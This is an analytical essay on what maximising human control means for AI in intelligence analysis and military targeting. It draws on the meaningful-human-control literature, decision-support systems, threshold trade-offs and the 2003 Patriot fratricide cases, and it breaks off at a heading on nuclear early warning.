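# What "maximising human control" can mean for AI used in intelligence analysis

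## How AI is used in intelligence analysis and where people decide

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into judgements that ministers, military commanders, police, border officials and others can act on. The information may come from intercepted messages, satellite photographs, phone records or human sources. In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as a delegation, in which decision-makers entrust observation and interpretation to a service that can look where they cannot.

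Analysts now delegate part of that work to software. Analytic AI is AI that filters, matches, ranks, predicts or summarises information for people who then decide. It is a type of decision-support system, meaning software whose outputs inform a human decision. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the everyday example of navigation software that proposes a route.

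A person normally makes the final decision when agencies use AI in intelligence analysis, and officials who defend these systems usually stress this. But that leaves open how much the person controls. Someone who approves the name at the top of a list has chosen only from the names on it. Other people, perhaps months earlier, chose the data behind the list, the question it was meant to answer and the score a name needs to be included. An agency that wants to maximise human control over such a system first has to know where people make all these choices.

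Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, has confirmed that GCHQ is building the newest AI into its analysis of collected data, to translate languages and to find rare items faster, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, expects AI to speed up tasks that take days or weeks. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that agencies can likely also map relationships between people, predict their movements and pick out intelligence targets. Outsiders can rarely be more certain than that, because the agencies do this work almost entirely in secret.

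### From an intercepted message to a decision

Suppose that an intelligence agency wants to find out who supplies explosives to an armed group across the border. (The figures in this example are made up.)

People make the first decisions before any software runs. A government committee puts arms supply near the top of the agency's priorities. A manager turns that priority into a question that a search can answer, and "who ships the explosives?" will bring up different people from "who is planning attacks?" Managers then choose which communications to collect, settling on two fibre-optic links that carry 20 million messages a day and the call records of one phone company. The later analysis will mostly miss people who use a different phone company.

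Real agencies make the same choice on a larger scale. Britain's parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the agencies, described GCHQ's process when it presented its *Privacy and Security Inquiry* (2015). About 100,000 channels carried the internet's traffic through fibre-optic cables, and GCHQ could reach a small percentage of them. Because processing the data takes resources, GCHQ tapped only a very small part of what it could reach, choosing the channels most likely to carry communications about threats to national security.

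Next, a filter discards all but 50,000 of the day's messages. It keeps those that contain the phone numbers of known suspects, certain place names or the words for explosives in three languages. Analysts and engineers wrote these rules and decided that the filter should delete whatever fails to match. GCHQ's systems worked similarly in 2015, according to the ISC. One collected messages tied to identifiers of known targets, and another applied selection rules that discarded most of what passed through. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a challenge to these interception powers, the European Court of Human Rights identified four stages: choosing the links, discarding traffic automatically in near real time, searching the remainder by computer, and examination by an analyst. People set the rules for the first three stages but read messages only in the fourth.

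A model then links the 50,000 messages to people. For example, two phone numbers move around the city together, so the model treats them as belonging to one man. It ends up with 4,000 people and a map of who contacts whom. People decide which records the model may join, how much evidence a link requires, and which past cases the engineers use to train it. A mistake at this step is hard to notice because everything that follows is filed under the wrong person.

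When a handful of analysts have 4,000 people to consider, a person or a system has to rank them. In 2015, according to the ISC, GCHQ's analysts received search results as a list and ranked the results themselves before opening any. In the invented case, a model does the ranking. It scores each person from 0 to 100 for resemblance to known suppliers and flags the 90 people who score above 80. A team leader chose 80 as the threshold, the score above which a system flags an item, partly because the team can look into only about ten people a day.

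In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) describe a well-known precedent for this kind of scoring. Skynet, an NSA programme, reportedly took call and location records from Pakistan's mobile network and scored people by how closely their routines matched those of couriers for terrorist groups. The scores informed drone strikes, among other operations, though the researchers add that such programmes were probably only one part of how the United States identified targets.

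To see what a threshold does, suppose the agency tests its ranking model on 1,000 people from a closed investigation, ten of whom turned out to be suppliers. With the threshold at 80, the model flags twelve people, eight of whom are suppliers. The other four are false positives, people the model flagged who are not suppliers. The two suppliers it did not flag are misses. Recall is the share of sought items that a system flags, here eight out of ten, or 80 percent.

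Now the team leader lowers the threshold to 60. The model flags forty people, nine of them suppliers. Recall rises to 90 percent and the misses fall to one, but false positives rise from four to 31. Calculation alone can't settle which setting is better, so someone has to judge whether it is worse to investigate 27 more people who supplied nothing or to overlook one more who did. When what the system is looking for is very rare, false positives can outnumber correct flags even if the system is accurate by most measures. An analyst who works through the flagged names will come across the false positives but, in live use, won't see the misses, because the model didn't flag them.

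A language model drafts a one-page assessment of the freight broker at the top of the list, concluding that the broker probably arranges deliveries through a warehouse near the port. Managers have decided which documents the model receives, how it should express doubt, and whether each statement in the draft links back to the original messages. Until recently an analyst would have written the page. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency had produced an intelligence report with no human involvement in the writing, probably the first of its kind according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Ellis expects AI "co-workers" in all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years. They are to help draft assessments, check findings and spot trends while people keep the important decisions, according to The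 Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. How much control people keep will depend largely on which decisions count as important.

An analyst then reviews the output before anyone acts on it. She decides how many of the underlying messages to open, whether to ask a linguist about a doubtful translation, and whether to accept, rewrite or reject the draft. According to Executive Gov, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has promised that the agency's use of AI will always need a person to "double-, triple-check" what the models produce. How much the analyst checks depends heavily on the time available. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional case from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, an analyst has three minutes to review a man whom the software has scored seven out of ten, the lowest score that counts as membership of the enemy's army.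 The analyst skips part of the evidence and confirms the score. The story is advocacy and its numbers are not evidence about any real army, but it shows how a threshold and a deadline can largely decide a case before the review begins.

Finally, an official or a commander chooses how to respond. They can do nothing, order more collection, put the broker on a watch list, pass the file to the police, or propose the warehouse for attack. From outside, this looks like the moment of decision.

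A single product can combine several of these steps. The American software company Palantir sells a platform called MetaConstellation. According to company claims reported in *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), it applies image recognition and language processing to many data sources at once and alerts users when conditions they have set are met. When one product takes over steps that people used to carry out one by one, the handovers at which someone might have objected disappear. Holland Michel warns in the ICRC study that a whole chain of decisions could shrink to a single choice to approve or refuse a proposed plan. Some intelligence professionals want the steps to overlap more. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes replacing the traditional cycle with one in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time.

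### Describing, predicting and recommending

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) identifies three functions of decision-support systems. They can describe, for instance by filtering and flagging information; predict, for instance where enemy troops will move; and recommend, by proposing a course of action or nominating a target. A single system may do any or all of these.

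In the explosives case, "these forty messages mention the warehouse" is a description, "a delivery is likely this week" is a prediction, and "search lorries at the northern crossing" is a recommendation. The user still has to interpret a description, whereas a recommendation already includes an interpretation, and the user must work backwards to find out what it is based on. For similar reasons, the ICRC is most cautious about predictions and recommendations. It contrasts software that labels a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle with software that reports 85 percent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and advises an artillery strike.

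Descriptions also influence the user. Blanchard and Bruun note that even a system that only sorts possible targets by priority affects which ones the user sees and concentrates on.

Older decision-support systems apply rules that a programmer wrote. One that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed will always give the same answer for the same inputs, and a user can check the formula. Machine-learning systems derive their rules from examples, so they can handle problems that nobody could write down as a formula. However, Holland Michel explains in the ICRC study that users may be unable to tell why such a system produced a particular output or predict what it will do with the next case.

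Predictions about individuals have attracted particular doubt. RUSI's *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, a 2020 study for GCHQ, says that systems that try to predict one person's behaviour are likely to be of limited value in judging threats. It gives a more favourable assessment of software that gathers material on a person from several sources and flags the significant items for an analyst. AI models have improved enormously since 2020, so the study is a weak guide to what they can do now, but its distinction between forecasting what a person will do and collecting what is already on record about them is still useful.

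### The targeting cycle

Where intelligence does support an attack, armed forces organise the work in a targeting cycle. Military doctrines divide it up differently. Blanchard and Bruun, who work at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condense several published versions into four phases:

1. Commanders set the overall goals of the targeting effort.
2. Staff identify targets, draw up target lists and choose the most suitable means of attack.
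3. Forces carry out the mission, in which they find the person or object and attack.
4. Staff assess how effective the attack was.

The phases often overlap or run at the same time, and people often return to an earlier one. Force is used in phase 3, but the decision to use it can begin in phase 1, 2 or 3.

Analytic AI could be used in all four phases. In June 2025 Blanchard and Bruun judged that using it to set goals, in phase 1, was more an aspiration than a practice, although wargaming software may influence goals indirectly. In phase 2, militaries reportedly already use it to propose and prioritise targets, for example by looking for people whose daily patterns resemble those of existing suspects. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems are the best-known cases. In phase 3 it can track a target's location or indicate which weapon is available and appropriate, and in phase 4 it can help estimate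 the damage. Some products cover several phases, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 project to search drone video by computer.

The warehouse near the port would enter the cycle in phase 2 through target nomination, in which a person, object or place is proposed for possible attack. Target vetting should follow, to check the accuracy of the intelligence behind the nomination. If the vetting officer has only the language model's draft, this check adds little, because any wrong link between a phone and a man is already in the draft. Analysts' habits therefore matter a great deal to attacks they do not order. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting work.

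### Analysis that ends without an attack

Much intelligence analysis happens outside the targeting cycle. Martin lists policymakers and law enforcement, as well as military planners, among the customers of intelligence. The ISC described bulk interception mainly as a way to discover threats, including cyber criminals and nuclear proliferators, so that agencies could then investigate particular people. The product may be a paragraph in a minister's morning briefing or a warning to a port that a dangerous cargo is coming. It may also affect someone's liberty. The ICRC lists decisions about whom to detain, and for how long, among the possible military uses of decision-support systems.

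In these cases there may be no single moment, like an order to fire, when a responsible person has to stop and ask whether the evidence is good enough. A minister who reads that a neighbouring government "probably" tolerates the explosives trade may harden a negotiating position weeks later, even though no one approved the sentence as grounds for doing so. A watch list spreads the decision out even further. If the analyst adds the freight broker to one, a border officer may stop him two years later based on a name and a category. The officer can't see the messages behind the entry and has no way of knowing that a model once treated the users of two phones as one man.

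## How human control was defined for autonomous weapons

The best-developed definitions of human control come from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action after someone has activated them. It is easier to ask who was in control of a weapon, which does its harm at a definite time and place, than of a watch list, which can harm someone years after anyone last looked at the evidence. But the person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, treats this uncertainty as the core problem.

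Two weapons are useful for testing the definitions. A missile-defence battery, such as the American Patriot or Israel's Iron Dome, fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Both can find, track and engage a threat without help from their crews, according to *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), and defences of this kind have existed for decades. A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, then dives into it. Many wait for an operator to pick the target, but the hypothetical one used here does not. It searches forty square kilometres of farmland and villages for up to three hours and destroys the first armoured vehicle its software recognises.

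### Control over each attack

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. It means that human involvement must be substantial and not a formality. Within a year, the phrase was a central theme of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Its vagueness helped, because states could agree that people should keep control before agreeing on what that involved.

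Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats at those talks, began to fill in the content. They start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, isn't in control in any substantive sense. Roff and Moyes then ask for four things:

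- predictable, reliable and transparent technology, so that a user can tell what it will do and find out why it did it
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the way the technology works and the place where it will operate
- timely human action, meaning that a person starts the process while the information behind it is still current, and that someone or something can intervene
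- accountability to a certain standard, so that identifiable people know they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

Roff and Moyes want human control over each individual attack. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions for civilians. From this, Roff and Moyes infer that a person must exercise legal judgement for each attack, so a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order.

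The missile battery meets this standard fairly well. Its task is narrow, its crew knows the airspace it covers, and a commander is accountable for it. Intervention is the weak point, since an interception may take only seconds, but Roff and Moyes allow another system to intervene. Requiring the crew to approve every launch would add little, because they would have a few seconds to decide and only the radar's own track to go on. Roff and Moyes don't count pressing a button in those conditions as control.

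The munition does worse because what the commander knew about the villages at launch may be wrong three hours later. Roff and Moyes observe that commanders become less able to predict the outcome as the area widens, the time lengthens and the surroundings grow more complex. But they don't say how much is too much, and the law is of limited help because nobody has settled how large or how long a single attack can be. An army could call the whole three-hour search one attack. Roff and Moyes anticipated this and wanted the requirement of human control to keep the definition of "attack" from becoming too broad. That makes the argument somewhat circular, because a person must control each attack, but what counts as one attack depends on how much a person can control.

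A 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists blames the word "meaningful" for the debate's troubles and proposes "mindful" instead. Roff and Moyes had already replied to this sort of complaint. They argued that the adjective only marks where policymakers still have to work out what form of control is necessary, and that a different adjective would leave the same work to do.

### Tracking and tracing

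In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory by drawing on the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A person may recognise a reason but be unable to act on it. Someone with agoraphobia, for example, may know that he ought to help a stranger in trouble outside but be unable to leave the house. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a weapon and the people around it as a single mechanism of this kind, and arrived at two necessary conditions for control, tracking and tracing.

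Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. Suppose a commander would not strike if children were present. The system tracks this reason if it would hold back with children there and go ahead without them, in a wide range of circumstances beyond those that came up in testing. A system can score perfectly in a test and still track the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

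Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how this can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimate the machine.

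Neither tracking nor tracing requires anyone to approve each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree on this with Peter Asaro and others, who hold that an operator must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. The relevant reasons may belong to designers or legislators, and the person who understands the system may have done their part long before the attack. An attack can also be under human control and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has the weapon under control and is culpable for that reason.

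The battery tracks its crew's reasons as long as everything it identifies as an enemy missile is one. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F-18 in Iraq. Ekelhof lists this among the cases in which automated weapons hit their own side. One remedy that wouldn't require better software is to keep friendly aircraft out of a battery's sector, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for driverless cars that can't cope with cyclists.

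Tracking is much harder to achieve with the munition. Its commander presumably doesn't want to kill soldiers who are surrendering or to hit a vehicle parked against an inhabited house, and software that recognises only a hull and a turret responds to neither reason. In an empty desert, the same software might track well enough. Tracing could succeed in both places if the commander had tested the munition thoroughly and knew what it couldn't detect.

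The account doesn't specify whose reasons count. An officer who needs the enemy's armour destroyed by morning and a legislator who wants no civilian deaths could reach opposite verdicts on the same munition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. People must decide which norms a system should follow before they can say whether it tracks them.

### Limits on target, time and place

Boulanin and colleagues begin with what the user of a weapon can actually adjust. Their legal standard is that the user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them as international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires. Part of that law resists calculation. An attack may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and no formula converts one into the other. At a workshop in 2019, some experts thought that better technology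 might eventually overcome such difficulties, while others thought that the law reserves these judgements for people whatever the technology. According to Boulanin and colleagues, both camps could nevertheless accept three kinds of practical measure:

- limits on the weapon's use, such as the types of target it may attack, how long it may operate and over what area, and a means of deactivating it
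- control of the surroundings, for instance by using it only where there are no civilians
- supervision by a person who can intervene.

Incoming missiles are one of their examples of targets that are military by nature, so the main control on the battery is a limit on the type of target it can attack. They expect human supervision in all but the most static and predictable conditions, so a crew would stay at the screens, mainly to switch the battery off if something unexpected enters its sector.

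For the munition, the measures translate into instructions to cut the search from forty square kilometres to two and from three hours to fifteen minutes, to launch only where the villagers have left, and to give an operator live video and a way to call off the dive. With each change, the commander knows more about what the munition will hit. The great advantage of the SIPRI and ICRC version over the more philosophical ones is that it can be turned into such instructions, although it sets no numerical limits, and someone still has to decide whether two square kilometres is small enough. Supervision is also easy to overrate. Boulanin and colleagues note that it preserves the option not to fire only if the supervisor has a way to intervene and the time to use it. An operator watching twelve munitions at once may not have time to intervene.

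### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States uses a different phrase in a Defense Department directive, which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, an Australian Army website, dates the directive's current form to January 2023.

A person can exercise judgement over a weapon without keeping control of it. Someone who lights a firework may have judged carefully that it is safe, but can do nothing more about it afterwards. On a natural reading, a munition that nobody can recall could satisfy the American phrase if the commander had studied the district properly before launch. Boulanin and colleagues would want a way to call it off, because the situation on the ground may change. For the battery, the looser American wording arguably fits better, because the judgement that matters there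 is when to turn on the automatic mode and against what, and "appropriate" allows for judgement at that stage.

Official wordings have since become more similar. NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, and British doctrine promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The text under negotiation at the UN combines the two sides' preferred terms, "judgment" and "control", by calling for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", as quoted in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026). The choice of phrase probably matters less than what a state thinks is appropriate for a given weapon.

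Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the required level of human control should depend on the weapon. The default would be a high level of control over selecting and engaging targets, with exceptions only where states have agreed on them for specific weapons. In every case, people would still guard against failures, answer for the outcome and act as moral agents. A missile-defence battery would be an obvious candidate for an exception, unlike a munition used over villages.

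### Control before anyone launches a weapon

Ekelhof thinks that people in this debate often look for control in the wrong place. She attended targeting courses and exercises, spoke with more than fifty military practitioners, and concluded that many people exercise control throughout the targeting process and that critical decisions come well before anyone launches a weapon.

NATO's version of the targeting cycle has six phases, and forces use weapons only in the fifth. Suppose NATO uses the munition in a campaign. Before the cycle begins, the alliance's governing council approves broad sets of targets, including enemy ground forces. Analysts study how those forces work as a system, which can take months. After target vetting, staff assess whether an attack would be lawful and serve the commander's objectives. At a board attended by legal and political advisers, the commander approves, rejects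 or suspends each proposed target. Specialists then match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians. Someone would probably choose the munition at this stage, and perhaps set how far and how long it may search.

The operator who launches an autonomous weapon has little left to decide. If the weapon destroys the wrong vehicle, the error may lie in the choice of weapon or in an analyst's assessment of the district from weeks before. A rule about what the operator must see and approve before launch would not correct either error.

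Roff and Moyes partly agree with Ekelhof. They also want human control in design, training and the systems of accountability that operate afterwards, but they deny that orders from senior levels can replace judgement about the particular attack. The dispute is largely about how long an earlier judgement remains valid. A board's reasons for approving an ammunition depot as a target probably still hold a day later, but they may not hold after a week if the target is a hospital that insurgents had taken over as a command centre. Ekelhof herself points out that the insurgents may have left by then and local people may have begun to move back in.

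With the munition, the board may never examine the vehicle that is attacked. It can approve attacks on armoured vehicles in the district, but the software selects which one to hit. Ekelhof's argument is therefore convincing as a case against relying on the last operator, but much weaker as a case for doing without one. She doesn't go that far, and she warns that autonomous technologies can shift responsibilities along the chain and leave nobody accountable. Tracing is a useful check because it requires someone in the chain who both understood the munition and expected to answer for it.

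Her analysis doesn't cover the battery, because forces acting in self-defence don't go through an elaborate targeting process. An article in Just Security describes a broader version of the distributed view, in which designers, commanders and operators share control throughout a system's life. This version can cover the battery, since engineers decide what the radar should treat as a missile, a commander decides when to use the automatic mode, and the crew decides when to turn it off.

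### What the person is there to do

People disagree about human control partly because they want it for different reasons. Davidovic (2025) argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that policies on military AI need a careful taxonomy of the ways people can exercise control. According to a summary by her institute, PRIO (2025), the paper separates the purpose of human involvement, its type and its target, meaning what a policy is supposed to govern.

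The types of human involvement include controlling a system, exercising judgement, deliberating, and merely ensuring that the system preserves someone's intent or values. A munition that hits the kind of vehicle its commander intended preserves her intent, even if she had no control over it after launch.

Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, identifies five purposes for human control and shows that where the person belongs depends on the purpose. If the purpose is safety, the person belongs wherever tests show the fewest mistakes result, which may be far from the decision to fire. If it is responsibility, a clear assignment matters most, and even an arbitrary one might do. If it is human dignity, a person generally has to be the final link in the chain leading to a death. If it is democratic engagement and consent, the people affected must be able to understand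 and challenge a decision, as a prisoner might challenge a risk score at a parole hearing. If it is to keep an institution stable and trusted, the mere appearance of control may be enough, though Davidovic doesn't say whether that is a good reason.

These purposes help to explain why the battery causes so little argument. It destroys missiles, so it raises little concern about dignity, and a named commander can take responsibility. On safety, Davidovic cites anti-missile defence as a case where the need for speed may rule out human control. The purposes conflict for the munition because there are people inside the vehicle. If the munition's software made fewer mistakes than tired operators do, two people who had signed the same statement in favour of meaningful human control could disagree about whether to keep an operator. Someone concerned only with safety might remove the operator, while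 someone concerned with dignity would insist on keeping one.

In her 2026 paper, Davidovic proposes that, whatever the purpose, human judgement must at a minimum be among the first things people would point to when they explain and justify what happened. If an investigator asks why the munition destroyed a particular vehicle, the answer "It was the first one the software recognised" refers to nobody's judgement. An answer that does refer to human judgement would be "The commander had confined the search to a road that only the enemy's column was using."

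## How an analytic system differs from an autonomous weapon

Suppose a loitering munition and a target-nomination system each mistake a farmer's tractor for an armoured vehicle. The munition dives into the tractor. The nomination system puts the tractor on a list, and the farmer is harmed only if someone believes the entry and orders an attack. Much of Blanchard and Bruun's comparison, published by SIPRI in June 2025, follows from this difference.

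### Carrying out a decision and informing one

An autonomous weapon carries out a decision that someone has already made in general terms. For example, a commander decides to attack armoured vehicles in a district, and the munition's software selects which vehicle to attack. An analytic system gives an officer information before the officer makes a particular decision. It might display a tractor with its location and a label, and the officer then decides what to do.

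The commander therefore has to foresee what the munition will do after launch, which is always partly uncertain, while the officer has to judge whether the screen gives a true picture. The screen may mislead even when nothing has malfunctioned, because designers build analytic systems to leave out most of what the sensors collect. The commander judges before launch that the attack is lawful, and the facts may have changed by the time the munition dives. The officer makes the legal judgement after seeing the system's output and may rely on that output too heavily.

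The munition operates only in phase 3 of the targeting cycle, when forces carry out the mission, but analytic systems can be used in several phases, so an early error can spread to later ones. If a system labels the tractor as armour in phase 2, staff may choose a heavier munition. If the same system then assesses the damage in phase 4, it may report that the attack destroyed an armoured vehicle.

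For weapons, Blanchard and Bruun point to the limits on target, place and time described earlier, and to a way of stopping the weapon. For analytic systems, they ask whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output. Stopping an analytic system does little good once an officer has read and believed its output.

Blanchard and Bruun write that an analytic system's error causes harm only if a person accepts false information and acts on it. This is true of the tractor, a false positive, but it fits missed detections less well. Suppose the system correctly identifies an armoured vehicle but overlooks a family in the house beside it. The officer may order the attack and kill the family without having seen any statement that could be challenged. Blanchard and Bruun do include incomplete information about civilians among the risks, but being able to question the system's outputs gives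 little protection against omissions.

Having a person between the analysis and the attack also doesn't guarantee less harm, because analytic systems let armies attack faster. Suppose an army's analysts nominate 50 targets a year and get one in ten wrong, which leads to five mistaken attacks. If a new system halves their error rate to one in twenty but lets them nominate 1,000 targets a year, the number of mistaken attacks rises to 50.

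### "A human makes the decision"

Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*, explains why decision support isn't a formal topic in the UN talks on autonomous weapons: in theory, people make the targeting decisions and the software only supports them. Frank Whitworth, as director of the American agency that runs Maven, described the Maven Smart System as a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

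1. An analytic system produces only information or advice, and nothing happens until a person acts on it.
2. That person is free to accept, change or reject what the system produces.
3. Someone who is free to reject a proposal controls whether it is carried out.
4. Therefore, human control is already present.

An analytic system generally has no effect until a person acts on its output. That changes when engineers connect the software to a weapon. Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programmes in which an analytic system can point a weapon at a target automatically.

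Operators are formally free to reject an output, but doing so can be risky for them. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, repeat a point from earlier work on AI ethics that an operator who wrongly overrides the system will take the blame personally, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the system. Operators who care about their careers therefore have a reason to agree with the system even when they have doubts.

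The weakest premise is that freedom to reject an output amounts to control. Amoroso and Tamburrini, writing earlier about weapons, gave people three roles. Amoroso and colleagues now treat one of these, guarding against failures, as particularly important for decision support. A person can't do this without some way of noticing a failure. An operator who has no time to check an output and nothing to check it against is still free to reject it, but can't know when to. Amoroso and colleagues call this a façade of control. Roff and Moyes had said much the same about a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates that they should.

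Time may be short because of the situation itself, as when a missile is on its way, or because the organisation expects people to keep up with the machine. Amoroso and colleagues cite Israel's reported use of AI to generate targets in Gaza as an example of the second. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks gives a figure of about 86 seconds per decision for the conflict between the United States and Iran, based on a widely cited pace of a thousand strikes in 24 hours. But this assumes that one team makes all the decisions in sequence. Ten teams working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes for each decision, and staff may have vetted some targets days before. The pace alone therefore doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the targets properly.

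Amoroso and colleagues propose to extend meaningful human control to decision support. They start from the ICRC's position on autonomous weapons, which they summarise as a demand that people be able to tell whether a weapon is confined to lawful targets, and to intervene. Their parallel demand for decision support is that people be in a position to:

- assess whether what the system has inferred from its data is true
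- form considered, well-informed judgements about its recommendations
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on them
- filter the information and advice it provides.

The analyst who reviews the draft on the freight broker would need to be able to open the intercepted messages and find out why the model treated two phones as belonging to one man. She would also need to know what her agency is likely to do to the broker if she approves the draft. On many desks, she could probably check the phone match on a quiet day but would rarely know what the agency is likely to do.

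To make this possible, Amoroso and colleagues want designers to slow the process down where the stakes are high, commanders to specify who is responsible for what, and trainers to teach scepticism as well as procedure.

One objection is that commanders have always relied on summaries by staff officers whose sources they had no time to read, and few people would say that those commanders had lost control of their armies. The comparison is fair, and it suggests that nobody should expect a commander to check everything. But a commander can ask a staff officer how sure they are and why they left something out, and the officer can be punished for a careless answer. An analytic system can make up for some of this by linking its statements to their sources, but a person still has to be responsible for its mistakes because the system can't be.

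*Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023), a report of a conference panel, records a more basic objection from Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law. She thinks meaningful human control is the wrong concept for military AI beyond autonomous weapons, for three reasons. First, it depends on people being able to control the machine's processes. Second, it requires the person to judge independently, but in practice nobody can separate the machine's influence from the person's. Third, it treats control as either present or absent, when it is a matter of degree. A user with five hours to decide, for example, will work with a system very differently from a user with one hour.

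The complaint about degree is easy to accommodate, because each of the four abilities above can be present to a greater or lesser extent. The complaint about independence is harder to answer. If everything the analyst knows about the broker came through the same software, she has no view of her own to compare with the draft. On the same panel, Neil Davison of the ICRC offered a partial answer by suggesting that users cross-check the output against other information. That works only if the other information is separate, because a second report based on the same mistaken link between two phones would seem to confirm the first.

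Wood and colleagues caution that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always transfer to another. The extended demand seems to suit a system that recognises vehicles, because an analyst can look at the image and see that the vehicle is a tractor. It is less clear what it would mean to assess the truth of a forecast that a delivery is "likely this week", since a week without a delivery wouldn't prove the forecast wrong.

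### The Patriot's mode switch

A crew can move a Patriot battery from one category to the other by changing its mode. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, describes the modes in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). The same radar tracks the same objects in both modes, but in semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

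Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the line between autonomous weapons and decision support has to depend on how people use a system. According to Woodcock, Klonowska instead asks whether the software can be connected to the means of applying force, whatever role a person has in between. By her test, the Patriot counts as an autonomous weapon in both modes. An inspector could apply her test more easily, since a connection is simpler to examine than a crew's habits. But it doesn't distinguish a system whose crew must approve every shot from one that fires unless the crew objects.

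The Patriot's record in Iraq in 2003 shows how easily people can lose track of which kind of system they are using. After a battery shot down a British Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any further launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which kept them from firing. Radar interference then produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. The officer believed that the decision to fire was still to come, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the order was in effect a decision to fire. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18.

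Accounts of the Tornado differ in emphasis. The British defence ministry, quoted in Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), wrote that the crew launched after the aircraft had met all the criteria for a hostile missile and had not answered an identification signal. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* puts more weight on automation and its speed. If the crew did choose to launch, they could have rejected the error but did not.

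*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an army study of the two incidents, traces them to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never properly covered this. The training consisted largely of drills, in a culture of "trusting the system without question". Hawley later concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. If so, semi-automatic mode counts as decision support only when the crew is capable of disagreeing with the system.

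The crews also had few real targets. According to Brookings, the first 30 days of combat included nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have been expected to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties. American Patriots engaged eleven objects in the war, nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of the engagements were mistakes. If every sortie had passed within view of a battery, which is unrealistic, an error rate of one in 20,000 would have been enough to produce two such mistakes.

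Afterwards, the US Air Force took over authority to approve Patriot shots. This restored human approval, but Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get permission when a ballistic missile is approaching. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios that contain surprises. The training matters as much as the control, because an operator who has never seen the system make a mistake has little reason to withhold approval.

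### Nuclear early warning

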